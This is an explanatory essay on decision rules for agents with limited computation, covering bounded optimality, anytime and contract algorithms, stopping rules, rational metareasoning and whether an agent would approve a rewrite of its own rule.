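# Decision rules for agents that cannot compute the best action, and whether the rules survive self-evaluation

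## What can a decision rule demand of an agent that cannot find the best action?

A decision rule is a method for choosing among actions. The best-known one is to maximize expected utility. For each action, the agent lists the outcomes that might follow, multiplies the utility of each outcome (a number for how much the agent wants it) by its probability given the action, and adds up the products:

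EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(s)

The agent then takes the action with the highest total. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have long treated this as the model of a rational choice. But people, firms and machines have too little time, memory and knowledge to complete the calculation outside very simple situations, so they need some other rule. If an agent can also inspect and rewrite its own decision procedure, as a computer program in principle can, it can use its rule to choose among rules, and it may not choose the one it has.

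Chess illustrates the first difficulty, which is that a best action can exist even when an agent cannot find it. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that either one player can force a win or both can force a draw, so every position has a best move. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that two ideal players would therefore never start a game, because one would resign at once or they would agree to a draw. Real players cannot work out the best move by checking every possibility. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) estimates that eight moves by each side from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Stuart Russell's *Defining Intelligence* (2017) says that we "can't even maximize utility on a chessboard", although a chessboard is a tiny world with known rules and no hidden information.

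A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible history of observations, and a program is the code that produces a policy when it runs on a particular machine. Many policies have no program that is fast enough. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) call a policy computable if some program eventually returns the right outputs, and feasible on a given machine if some program returns them at the right moments. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the best move if it had enough time. Under tournament rules, however, its policy is to make no move until it loses on time, because doing nothing while the search runs counts as part of the agent's behavior.

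### Four standards of rationality

What, then, should a rational agent optimize? Russell and Subramanian distinguish four answers.

At every instant, a perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed so far. In a tournament against human grandmasters, it would instantly play the move that earns the most points on average against those opponents. Choosing takes computation, and computation takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

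An agent with calculative rationality eventually arrives at the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. The exhaustive chess program meets this standard, though it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Early AI researchers mostly aimed for this standard and hoped to speed up their programs afterwards. Russell and Subramanian suspect that such designs are poor starting points, but they admit they have no proof.

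Metalevel rationality optimizes deliberation in an agent with two levels. The object level chooses actions in the world, and the metalevel chooses which computations to run before acting. In a chess program, the object level expands positions in the tree of possible games and carries the evaluations back to the current move, while the metalevel decides which position to expand next and when to stop. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality in 1971 and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". But choosing the best sequence of computations is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original problem, so there is a risk of regress. Good proposed a fairly simple metalevel procedure for chess, but it was far from optimal. Russell and Subramanian find it hard to see how an agent could justify such a shortcut while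 considering only the decision in front of it.

Russell and Subramanian prefer bounded optimality, which requires an agent to run the best program that its machine can run in a given class of environments. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them does best, and some real agent can always meet the standard. Identifying such a program can still be hopeless. Russell and Subramanian decline, for example, to name the best chess program for a PC with eight megabytes of memory.

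The study of bounded rationality grew out of Simon's work in the 1950s. Simon wanted to replace the "economic man" of textbooks with an agent whose information and computing capacity match those of real organisms, and observed that some of the constraints in a decision problem lie inside the organism. Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing, or taking an option that is good enough. Russell and Subramanian credit Simon with raising the question but complain that no general prescriptive theory came of it. They say that one could calculate the best threshold for "good enough" for some problems, but the rest of the agent's design stayed the same.

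Russell thinks the notion of a rational action has no meaning for a bounded system, and that one can only ask how to design the system's program so that it does best on average. The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*. He describes a traveller who wants a hotel room under $150, within five miles of a conference, with three stars and breakfast, and who books the first that qualifies. The traveller rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely adequate one at the top of the price range. The method was sensible, but the booking was poor, and the traveller would probably reverse it on reflection. Many theorists, following Simon, reply that an act is rational whenever a rational procedure produced it. Thorstad objects that the act and the procedure should be judged separately.

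An example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* favours separating the best act from the procedure for finding it. Someone offers you £100 if you name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The best thing you could do is say "181 and 457", and you are able to say those words. But you lack a method for getting from an arbitrary five-digit number to its factors in ten seconds. Philosophers often appeal here to "ought implies can", the principle, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, that an agent's limits constrain what a norm may require of it. In this case the principle applies to the procedure rather than the act, because you can already perform the act. So a decision rule can describe the best act for any agent, but it can reasonably demand only a procedure that the agent is able to run.

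### Three kinds of limit

An agent might miss the best action for several reasons, which writers on the subject tend to conflate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational *homo economicus* as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve the resulting optimization problem. An agent can have the information and foresight but lack the computation to solve the problem, as in chess, where a player knows the rules, the position and the value of a win.

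An agent may also know too little about the world, which is a different problem from having too little computing power. Simon describes a person selling a house who receives offers one at a time and must answer each before seeing the next, which no amount of computing power would reveal. Expected utility theory handles this kind of ignorance fairly well because it takes probabilities from the agent's own beliefs, so even a perfectly rational agent need not be omniscient. It does less well when the agent cannot list the possible outcomes, since, as Simon points out, the classical scheme does not allow for unanticipated consequences.

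The standard theory can't treat a shortage of computation as one more kind of uncertainty, because it represents only what an agent has not observed, and not what the agent has yet to work out. In the factoring example, the fact that 181 times 457 is 82,717 follows from arithmetic you already accept. The rules of probability therefore require you to be certain of it already, even though you are not.

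The agent may also have an unreliable statement of what is wanted. Russell and Subramanian put the utility function outside the agent, where it defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not contain a copy. If it does, the copy may be wrong. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds and selects designs, was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit. The resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein use this example to show that good results in test conditions are not enough, but it also illustrates a wrong objective, because the circuit produced the signal the search was selecting for without being the device anyone wanted. A faster machine helps with too little computation and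 more observation helps with too little knowledge, but neither corrects a wrong objective. Both can make matters worse, because they make the agent better at finding actions that score well for the wrong reasons.

### Three tests of a rule

An agent that can choose its own rule can also disapprove of the one it has. Three properties capture different ways of avoiding this.

An agent has *dynamic consistency* if its later choices match the plan it would have picked at the start. Suppose that in January an agent prefers $110 on March 2 to $100 on March 1, but takes the $100 when March 1 arrives. It has learned nothing in between, but it weighs a day's delay more heavily when the delay is close. The entry *updateless decision theory* on the forum LessWrong gives this pattern, known as hyperbolic discounting, as a standard case of dynamic inconsistency.

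An agent has *reflective consistency* if it approves of a successor that uses the same decision rule. The successor can be the agent itself after a rewrite or a new agent built to take over. The usual counterexample is an agent that follows causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave a second box holding a thousand dollars. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, so the agent takes both boxes because their contents are already settled. But if the agent could rewrite itself before the prediction, it would install a rule that takes only the closed box, because the rewrite would cause the predictor to put the million in.

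An agent has *reflective stability* if it approves only of successors that use its own rule. An agent that maximizes the number of parcels it delivers would ordinarily refuse a rewrite that made it settle for fewer, because fewer parcels would arrive. An agent that accepts any successor good enough to reach a set level may approve of several other rules as well as its own. It would then be reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

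In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) express the same idea in terms of trust between an agent's earlier and later selves. The earlier self trusts the later one if it would not prefer to modify it, given the chance. They add that this claim only makes sense relative to a specific set of possible modifications. For example, an agent that would change nothing if it could edit only one line of its code might make changes if it could edit all of it.

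All three tests take the agent's standpoint rather than the designer's. A designer picks a rule before the agent acts, using the designer's own utility function, and considers how the rule does across many situations. The agent judges the rule by its own goals and beliefs, from inside its current situation. The two can disagree even when they want the same thing. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the probability p that the other program cooperates as fixed expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. It therefore defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1. A designer writing the code for both copies would have them cooperate, and each would get 2.

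A designer who can edit one program after the copying but before the play does best to make it defect, because the other program no longer changes with it. Many decision theorists hold that defection is rational even against a perfect copy. They can accept every number above, but they reject the step from "a designer would have written a cooperator" to "the agent should now cooperate". Soares and Fallenstein take that step, and they think it still holds when the copy is imperfect. If the opponent matches the agent's move nine times in ten, agents that cooperate average 1.8 and agents that defect average 1.2.

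A rule can perform well and still fail a test of self-evaluation. An agent that follows causal decision theory may never meet anyone who predicts its choices, and so earn as much as any rival, yet it would still rewrite itself if it expected to face Newcomb's problem. An agent may also abandon its rule for reasons unrelated to any flaw in the rule. If a rich eccentric pays a fortune to any agent that stops maximizing expected utility, a maximizer will stop. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases with a fairness assumption, which says that how well an agent does may depend on how it behaves, but not on how it thinks or which programming language it runs in. They point out that without some assumption of this kind, the environment could punish agents for keeping their rule.

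Passing the test of reflective consistency also does not show that a rule is good. An agent whose rule is always to choose the option that changes least will decline a better rule, because accepting it would be a change. This agent is reflectively consistent and even reflectively stable, but it would not leave a burning building. The same problem arises with more serious candidates. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes two rules that both seem to be reflectively consistent, in different ways. One is updateless decision theory, on which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. The other is "son of CDT", the rule that an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) would choose as a replacement for its own. We therefore cannot use the test to choose between them. The entry also concludes that an AI with a bad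 decision theory may see nothing in it to fix, so designers cannot count on the AI to correct itself.

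## How can an agent have an answer ready whenever it is interrupted?

The exhaustive chess program loses on time because it has no move until its search is over. Practical programs avoid this by searching one move deep, then two, then three, and keeping the best move from the last depth they completed. They have a move ready when the clock runs down, and the move is usually better the longer they have searched. A method with this property is called an anytime algorithm.

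The term comes from Dean and Boddy's *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). In their example, objects arrive on a conveyor belt at irregular intervals, and a robot must classify each one and react before it reaches the end. Longer analysis of the camera image makes a correct classification more likely, but the time available varies because the belt may speed up or several objects may arrive together. A classifier that always takes four seconds is too slow for an object three seconds from the end, and it can't use the extra time when the belt is slow.

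Dean and Boddy want algorithms with three properties. The robot can suspend and resume the algorithm with almost no overhead, the algorithm returns some answer whenever it stops, and the answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. The algorithm takes the problem, such as an image, as input, without a time limit. When interrupted, it returns the best answer so far.

A performance profile records how good an anytime algorithm's answer is likely to be after each amount of running time. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, distinguishes three measures of quality: the probability that the answer is correct, its distance from the exact answer, and its level of detail. The profile of a conventional algorithm is a single step, because the algorithm gives no answer until it finishes and a full-quality answer afterwards. The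 profiles of most useful anytime algorithms climb steeply at first and then flatten.

When profiles flatten in this way, the robot can also divide its time among several objects. Dean and Boddy's scheduler starts from the last deadline and works backwards in small slices, giving each slice to whichever object still on the belt at that moment would gain most from it. It works backwards because only the last object can use the time after the others have gone. With small enough slices, the schedule comes as close to optimal as one likes, provided that the reactions are independent of one another and take negligible time. Dean and Boddy warn that the problem can become arbitrarily complex if reactions take time too.

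Eric Horvitz had much the same idea a year earlier and called it flexible computation. His *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) objects to the habit in computer science of treating an unfinished computation as worthless. Horvitz wanted methods whose partial results gain value smoothly with more time and reach the ideal answer with enough of it.

### Algorithms that need a deadline

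Some algorithms give better answers with more time but need their time limit as an input. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) calls these contract algorithms, as opposed to interruptible ones. A contract algorithm that stops early may have nothing useful to return.

Zilberstein's example of an automated repair system shows why the limit matters. The system first diagnoses a fault and then chooses a treatment. Suppose that each stage has the profile 1 − e^(−λt), where a larger λ means faster improvement, and that the quality of the whole is the sum of the two. If the total time is t, the best amount to spend on diagnosis is

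x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

With λ₁ = 2 for diagnosis and λ₂ = 1 for treatment, diagnosis should take 56% of a one-minute limit but only 41% of a three-minute limit. So the system cannot divide its time well without knowing the total, and if it has to stop during diagnosis, it has no treatment to offer.

Contract algorithms are nevertheless often easier to build and maintain, partly because they use simpler data structures (*Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, 2020). Russell and Zilberstein found a way to convert any contract algorithm into one that can be interrupted. The agent runs it with a limit of one second, then starts again with two seconds, then four, then eight, and keeps the answer from the longest run it has finished.

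The eight-second run ends at second 15, since 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, and the sixteen-second run ends at second 31. The worst time to interrupt the sixteen-second run is just before it ends, when the agent has worked for almost 31 seconds and has only the answer from the eight-second run. The ratio of time worked to the length of the last finished run is then about 31/8, a little under 4. This ratio gets closer to 4 in later rounds but never reaches it, so at any time t after the first run, the agent has finished a run of length at least t/4.

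A machine four times faster makes up this loss. In t seconds it does as much work as the original machine in 4t, so its longest finished run is equivalent to at least t seconds on the original. Whenever it is interrupted, the faster machine has an answer at least as good as the original would have produced if given the deadline in advance. The argument assumes only that a longer run never gives a worse answer.

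Doubling is the best choice of growth rate. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4 for doubling and 4.5 for either tripling or growing by half. Large steps leave the agent waiting a long time for the next answer, and small ones waste time on runs that it soon replaces. No sequence of lengths gets below 4, and Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, prove that only doubling schedules achieve 4. There is no guarantee for an interruption that arrives before the first run ends, so the agent also needs a default action that takes no computing.

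### Three procedures on two machines

Russell and Subramanian give a small example in which an agent has three procedures, written as (quality, seconds): r₁ = (0.2, 2), r₂ = (0.5, 5) and r₃ = (0.7, 7). The construction uses the best procedure for each of the deadlines 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. No procedure fits into one second, only r₁ fits into two or four, and r₃ is the best that fits into eight, so the sequence is nothing, r₁, r₁, r₃.

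On the fourfold machine, r₁ takes 0.5 seconds and r₃ takes 1.75 seconds. The agent has an answer of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds. It repeats r₁ without improving the answer until 1 second has passed, then runs r₃ and reaches quality 0.7 at 2.75 seconds.

Russell and Subramanian compare this with running r₁, r₂ on the original machine. That sequence is optimal for the original machine if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the first ten seconds. It reaches a quality of 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7. The doubling sequence on the fast machine never has a lower-quality answer at any point. On the original machine, however, the doubling sequence would take 11 seconds to reach 0.7, which is past the last possible deadline. The final column below gives the average quality at the deadline, counting no answer as zero.

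| Sequence | Machine | Reaches 0.2 | Next improvement | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, r₁, r₁, r₃ | four times faster | 0.5 s | 0.7 at 2.75 s | 0.55 |
| r₁, r₂ | original | 2 s | 0.5 at 7 s | 0.25 |
| nothing, r₁, r₁, r₃ | original | 2 s | 0.7 at 11 s | 0.16 |

So on equal hardware the doubling sequence does noticeably worse than one fitted to the deadlines, but the designer can use it without knowing anything about the deadlines. Finding the best program for known deadlines is a separate problem, which belongs with bounded optimality.

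A forecast of the interruption can recover part of the loss. The agent can shift its doubling schedule so that a run ends exactly at the predicted moment, which reduces the ratio from 4 to 2 if the forecast is right and keeps it at 4 in the worst case. But a small error in the forecast can remove almost all of this gain. If the forecast is minute 8, the agent times a four-minute run to end then, and an interruption one second earlier leaves it with the answer from a two-minute run and a ratio of almost 4. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that every schedule that guarantees 2 with a correct forecast and 4 in the worst case has this weakness. They also study forecasts that give a probability distribution over interruption times. With these, the agent can always get the ratio, now measured on average, down to about 2.77, and for the hardest distribution they examine, performance declines gradually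 as the forecast gets worse. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) considers forecasts that improve while the agent is working, so that it can revise its schedule at the end of a run.

### Deciding when to stop

Often nothing interrupts the agent, and it must decide for itself when further thought is no longer worth the delay. Russell and Subramanian note that a doubling program cannot in general do this without information about how utility changes with time. They give the program either a quality level at which to stop or, when deadlines are random, a signal that the deadline has arrived.

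Horvitz illustrates the problem with a patient in intensive care who has breathing difficulties. A computer is estimating the probability of a condition that needs costly treatment. More computation makes the estimate more precise, but the value of any estimate falls while the patient waits. The net value rises to a peak and then declines, and the computer should stop at the peak even though more computation would still improve the estimate. The best method also depends on the urgency. Horvitz compares random sampling, which improves more in the long run, with a simplified model that improves faster at the start. In his curves, which are illustrative rather than measured, sampling initially has the higher peak, but the simplified model has the higher peak if the patient suddenly runs short of oxygen.

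An agent can set its stopping time in advance if its performance profile and the loss from delay are both predictable. More often, progress varies from run to run. For this case, Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, have the agent check its current answer at intervals and use a *dynamic* performance profile, which gives the probability of reaching quality q′ after a further time Δt when the current quality is q.

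Under the simplest monitoring rule, the agent looks one step ahead and continues if the expected improvement from that step exceeds the value lost to the delay. The difference between the two is a short-sighted estimate of the value of computation. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that this rule is optimal if checking takes negligible time, the expected gain from a step never grows as the answer's quality rises, and each further second of delay loses at least as much value as the last.

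The one-step rule fails when progress stalls before a large improvement. Suppose an agent runs r₁ and then r₃ on the original machine, and each second reduces net value by 0.05. At second 2, its answer has quality 0.2. The next second would bring no improvement, so under the one-step rule the agent stops with a net value of 0.10. If it had continued to second 9, its answer would have had quality 0.7 and a net value of 0.25.

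Hansen and Zilberstein avoid this by working backwards from the algorithm's maximum running time. If U(q, t) is the utility of acting at time t on an answer of quality q, the value of being in that position is

V(q, t) = max { U(q, t), Σ P(q′ | q, Δt) · V(q′, t + Δt) }

where the sum runs over the possible next qualities q′. The agent stops if the first term is larger and continues if the second is. A designer can compute the whole table of decisions beforehand, so the agent only has to look up the entry for its current quality and time. Hansen and Zilberstein extend the method to cases where checking has a cost of its own, so that the agent also plans when to check next.

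However, the agent may not know how good its current answer is. In the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, the agent can measure the length of its current tour but may not know the length of the shortest one. A tour of length 260 is nearly optimal if the shortest possible tour is 250, but poor if the shortest is 100. The monitor then has to estimate quality, for example from a bound on how far the tour can be from the best one.

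### When the profile is wrong

The doubling construction does not use a performance profile, so its factor of four is safe from the profile errors that affect an agent choosing its procedures or its stopping time with one. Russell and Subramanian bound the loss from these errors for the choice of procedures. Suppose an agent learns its procedures from experience, each within ε of the best possible for its running time, and estimates the quality of each to within δ. If it knows the running times and the distribution of deadlines, the program it assembles falls short of the best one by at most ε + 2δ. The error δ counts twice because the agent may overrate the program it picks and underrate the one it passes over.

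Monitoring helps when a particular run goes unusually well or badly, but it protects less against a false profile, because the monitor uses that profile to predict improvement. Suppose the profile gives a 10% chance each second that the answer's quality will jump from 0.2 to 0.7, and each second of delay reduces the answer's value by 0.04. The expected gain from another second is 0.05, so the agent continues. If the true chance is 2%, the expected gain is only 0.01, and the agent loses 0.03 on average with every second it waits. A long spell without progress is evidence that the profile is wrong. But Hansen and Zilberstein's basic profile depends only on current quality, which has not changed, so the agent keeps waiting until it reaches the maximum running time.

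### Would the agent approve of a rewrite?

The test of reflective consistency doesn't apply to an anytime algorithm alone, because the algorithm supplies answers of different quality at different times but no standard for comparing them. The agent gets that standard from its stopping rule and the utilities on which the rule is based.

Suppose an agent runs r₁ and then r₂ on the original machine, and can rewrite itself to run only r₃. If its deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the first ten seconds, it should refuse the rewrite, because its average quality would drop from 0.25 to 0.21. If it always has exactly eight seconds, it should accept, because its final quality would be 0.7 instead of 0.5. An agent that is content with any answer of quality at least 0.2, however long it takes, would be satisfied with either program.

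A rewrite that gives an equal or better answer at every moment can still leave an agent worse off if the agent decides when to stop by looking only one step ahead. Suppose the current algorithm's answer improves in quality by 0.1 each second until it reaches 0.7, and net value is quality minus 0.05 for each second used. The agent runs the algorithm for all seven seconds and ends with a net value of 0.35. Now suppose a rewrite gives an answer of quality 0.3 immediately, which stays at 0.3 for three seconds and then improves as before. The agent sees no improvement in the next second, so it stops at once with a net value of 0.3. It would do better to reject the rewrite, or to adopt it together with a stopping rule that looks further ahead.

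## How can an agent tell which computation is worth its cost?

An agent that monitors one anytime algorithm only has to decide when to stop it, but most agents must also decide what to compute. A chess program can look more deeply into any of thirty moves, and a forecaster with one supercomputer can simulate a tornado's effect on any of several cities. *Rational metareasoning* is the proposal that an agent should choose its computations by expected utility, as it chooses its actions. A computation is worth running only if it might change what the agent does and the expected improvement outweighs the time and other resources it uses.

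J. E. Matheson made this proposal in 1968, drawing on a theory of the value of information that R. A. Howard had published two years earlier. I. J. Good independently suggested the same method for chess programs in 1968, before he coined the term "type II" rationality. Horvitz and others developed the idea in the 1980s. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then treated deliberation as a sequence of decisions, each depending on the results so far, and used their theory to control the search in an Othello program.

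### The metalevel decision problem

A simple formal version comes from Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*. An agent has to pick one of several options, and the utility Uᵢ of option i is uncertain. Before it picks, it can run computations, such as simulating one of the options once. The state s is the list of results so far, and μᵢ(s) is the expected utility of option i given those results. In each state the agent either pays c for another computation or stops and takes the option with the highest μᵢ(s). The value of being in state s, if the agent deliberates as well as possible from then on, is

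V(s) = max { maxᵢ μᵢ(s), max_E [ −c + Σₑ P(e | s) · V(s, e) ] }

The first term is the payoff for stopping. The second is the value of the best available computation E, averaged over its possible results e. The value of computation for E is the bracketed quantity minus the payoff for stopping. The agent should run the computation with the highest value, and stop when none has a positive value.

This formula has the same structure as Hansen and Zilberstein's stopping rule, but the agent now also chooses what to compute. The formula also lets the agent treat unfinished computation as a kind of uncertainty, which the standard theory does not. The agent has not yet seen the result of a computation, so it can assign probabilities to it as it would to the outcome of an experiment.

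Two facts follow almost at once. Leaving its cost aside, a computation can never lower the expected value of the agent's choice, because the agent is free to ignore the result. And the agent cannot expect to deliberate for very long. The best it could hope for is to learn every utility exactly, so the total it spends must on average be no more than that knowledge is worth. Hay and colleagues state this as a bound on the expected number of computations N under the optimal policy:

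E[N] ≤ (E[maxᵢ Uᵢ] − maxᵢ μᵢ(s)) / c

### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

Suppose one option is worth 0.7 for certain. The other is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The agent can simulate the uncertain option at a cost of 0.01 per simulation. After s successes in n simulations, its estimate of the success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This estimate starts at 1/2, so the agent would take the certain option if it had to choose at once.

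The one-step rule for monitoring anytime algorithms also applies here, where it is called the *myopic* rule. The agent treats each computation as if it were the last. In the example, one success would raise the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, and a failure would lower it to 1/3. The agent would take the certain option either way, so the simulation seems to waste 0.01, and the myopic agent stops.

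But two successes would raise the estimate to 3/4, and the agent would then switch. Suppose it plans to simulate once, stop if the simulation fails, and otherwise simulate once more. The chance of two successes is 1/3, and switching would then gain 0.05, so the expected gain is 0.0167. The agent always runs the first simulation and runs the second with probability 1/2, for an expected cost of 0.015. This plan is slightly better than acting without simulating, and a longer plan is better still.

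| Plan | Chance of switching | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulate once | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | −0.0100 |
| Until a failure or two successes | 1/3 | 0.0167 | 0.0150 | 0.0017 |
| Until a failure or three successes | 1/4 | 0.0250 | 0.0183 | 0.0067 |
| Until a failure or four successes | 1/5 | 0.0267 | 0.0208 | 0.0058 |

Working backwards through the formula for V confirms that the plan with three successes is the best of all plans, including those that continue after a failure. A faster computer would not help the myopic agent. One simulation cannot change its choice, so it stops simulating at any cost above zero, even though knowing the exact success rate would be worth 0.045.

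The myopic rule can make an agent stop computing too early, but never too late. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic agent runs a computation, the optimal agent would run one too. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, point out that the rule is optimal if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. This condition fails in the example, where the first simulation doesn't improve the decision but the second does.

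A myopic manager can make the same mistake in the tornado problem. In a model that Callaway and colleagues use, evacuating a city costs 1, failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits hard costs 20, and each city starts with a 10% chance of being hit hard. Staying therefore has an expected cost of 2, so evacuating is better. One simulation that shows no serious damage lowers the chance to 5%, where staying and evacuating cost the same, so a single simulation cannot improve the decision. A second such result would lower the chance to 3.3% and the expected cost of staying to 0.67, which is less than the cost of evacuating. A myopic manager would evacuate without running either simulation.

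### Deliberation without a fixed limit

The bound on E[N] limits the average length of deliberation, but a particular deliberation can run much longer. In the first example the agent never needs more than three simulations. Hay and colleagues give another in which no number of simulations guarantees a decision. One option succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability, and the agent can learn which only by simulating it. Each success doubles the odds in favour of two thirds and each failure halves them, so the agent only needs to track successes minus failures.

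If a simulation costs 0.005, the optimal policy is to keep simulating until successes and failures differ by two. Starting from a tie, the next two simulations produce another tie with probability 4/9, which returns the agent to where it began. The agent stops after 3.6 simulations on average, but about three times in ten thousand it is still going after twenty, and the number of simulations has no upper limit.

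The simulations in such a run cost more than the decision was ever worth. Learning the second option's success rate for certain would have been worth about 0.083 at the start, and seventeen simulations cost 0.085. A rational agent can still let this happen, because it cannot recover the earlier costs, and when the results are tied again, another simulation is worth exactly what it was at the beginning. A hard limit has to come from somewhere else, such as a deadline, which Hay and colleagues note can be added by including the remaining budget in the state.

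### Why bandit rules solve a different problem

Many game programs choose their simulations with rules designed for *bandit problems*. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to win as much as possible over many pulls. Under a good rule, the gambler mostly pulls the machine that seems best and sometimes tries others to learn about them. The program MoGo had great success at Go with UCT, which applies such a rule at every branch of the tree of possible moves.

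Hay and colleagues object that simulating a move differs from pulling a slot machine's lever. The gambler gives up money by playing a poor machine, whereas simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. A bandit rule therefore simulates options with low estimates too rarely, even when simulating one of them again is the computation most likely to change the decision. And since bandit rules are designed for endless sequences of pulls, they don't specify when the agent should stop simulating and act.

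The two problems also differ mathematically. In a standard class of bandit problems, the agent can score each machine using only that machine's record and always pull the one with the highest score. This method does not work for choosing computations. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, option B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and a third option has a known value. The agent can compute the exact value of A or of B, and each computation subtracts 0.2 from its payoff.

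If the third option is worth 0, the agent should look at A first, for an expected net value of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with B. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should look at B first, for 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with A. Finding out about B is more useful in the second case because the agent has a fallback worth 1 if B turns out badly. A score based on A alone or B alone could not produce this reversal, because A and B are the same in both cases.

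Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a strong Go program of the time, so that it chose simulations at the current position by their estimated value and used UCT deeper in the tree. They had no prior probabilities for the quality of Go moves, so they used an upper bound on the value of further simulations, based on how likely those simulations were to change which move looked best. When this bound fell below a threshold, the program moved and saved its unused simulations for later turns. On a 9×9 board, it won up to 64% of its games against Pachi's ordinary UCT engine, with 1,000 games for each setting.

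The advantage was largest at intermediate budgets. When the budget was small, stopping early led to bad moves, and when it was large, the saved simulations helped little later. The test therefore supports choosing, stopping and saving together, but does not isolate the effect of choosing simulations. However, in separate tests on one-off choices among 25 options, where all methods used the same fixed number of simulations, the value-based rules still did considerably better than the bandit rule.

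The Go program also needed a threshold for how useful a simulation had to be to be worth running. The rules of Go don't define one. Hay and colleagues point out that running a simulation now gives up the value it would have had at a later move. They could not calculate that value directly, so they chose the threshold by playing trial games. An agent with a fixed computing budget faces the same problem whenever it has more than one decision to make.

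### Would the agent keep its own rule?

Suppose the myopic agent can rewrite itself before it faces the choice between the certain 0.7 and the uncertain option, and can calculate the expected value of whole policies in its own model. It will find that its present rule has a net gain of 0 and that simulating until a failure or three successes has a net gain of 0.0067. It should adopt the second policy according to its own utilities and beliefs, so the myopic rule is not reflectively consistent here.

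That verdict depends on how the agent evaluates the rewrite. If it considered only the next computation, it would see a guaranteed loss of 0.01 and keep its current rule. Looking only one computation ahead makes the rule stop too early, and it can also prevent the agent from noticing this fault.

The optimal metalevel policy passes the self-evaluation test. By definition, no other way of choosing among the same computations has a higher expected value in the agent's model, so the agent expects no gain from switching. It might accept a rule that does equally well, and it would welcome a rewrite that made simulations use less compute, but neither is a reason to abandon its own rule.

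This approval is reliable only if the model is accurate. Suppose the uncertain option in fact succeeds 60% of the time. An agent that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely will run 1.96 simulations on average, and 22% of the time it will see three successes and wrongly switch. It loses about 0.04 on average, while the myopic agent takes the 0.7 at once and loses nothing. The optimizing agent would still approve of its policy beforehand, because that policy is the best one available under its model.

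The optimal policy can also be too hard to find. It is easy to find in the example, because Hay and colleagues prove that an agent choosing between one known and one unknown option never needs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, where λ is the known payoff. With λ = 0.7 and c = 0.01, the limit is 18, so there are fewer than 200 combinations of successes and failures to check.

Deciding how to divide computation gets much harder as problems grow. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing time among anytime algorithms working on different problems is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Dividing deliberation among competing actions is NP-hard (at least as difficult), even when evaluating each action is extremely simple.

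*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) considers agents such as a Mars rover that must plan while a sandstorm approaches. It shows that the metalevel problem, choosing optimally between thinking and acting, is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself, though it still takes appreciably more computation. In the proof's construction, the agent runs its planner to the end to set up the metalevel problem, so it already has its plan before it can start solving that problem. The paper therefore uses a myopic approximation, which the agent reapplies at every step so that it can still decide to think later.

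### Learning which computations to run

An agent can also learn a good approximation from practice. Callaway and colleagues note that, if the agent continues well afterwards, the benefit of a computation is at least the benefit of deciding right after it and at most the benefit of perfect information. Both bounds are easier to calculate than the benefit itself. Their algorithm estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mixture of such quantities, minus a multiple of the cost, and finds the weights that work best over many practice problems.

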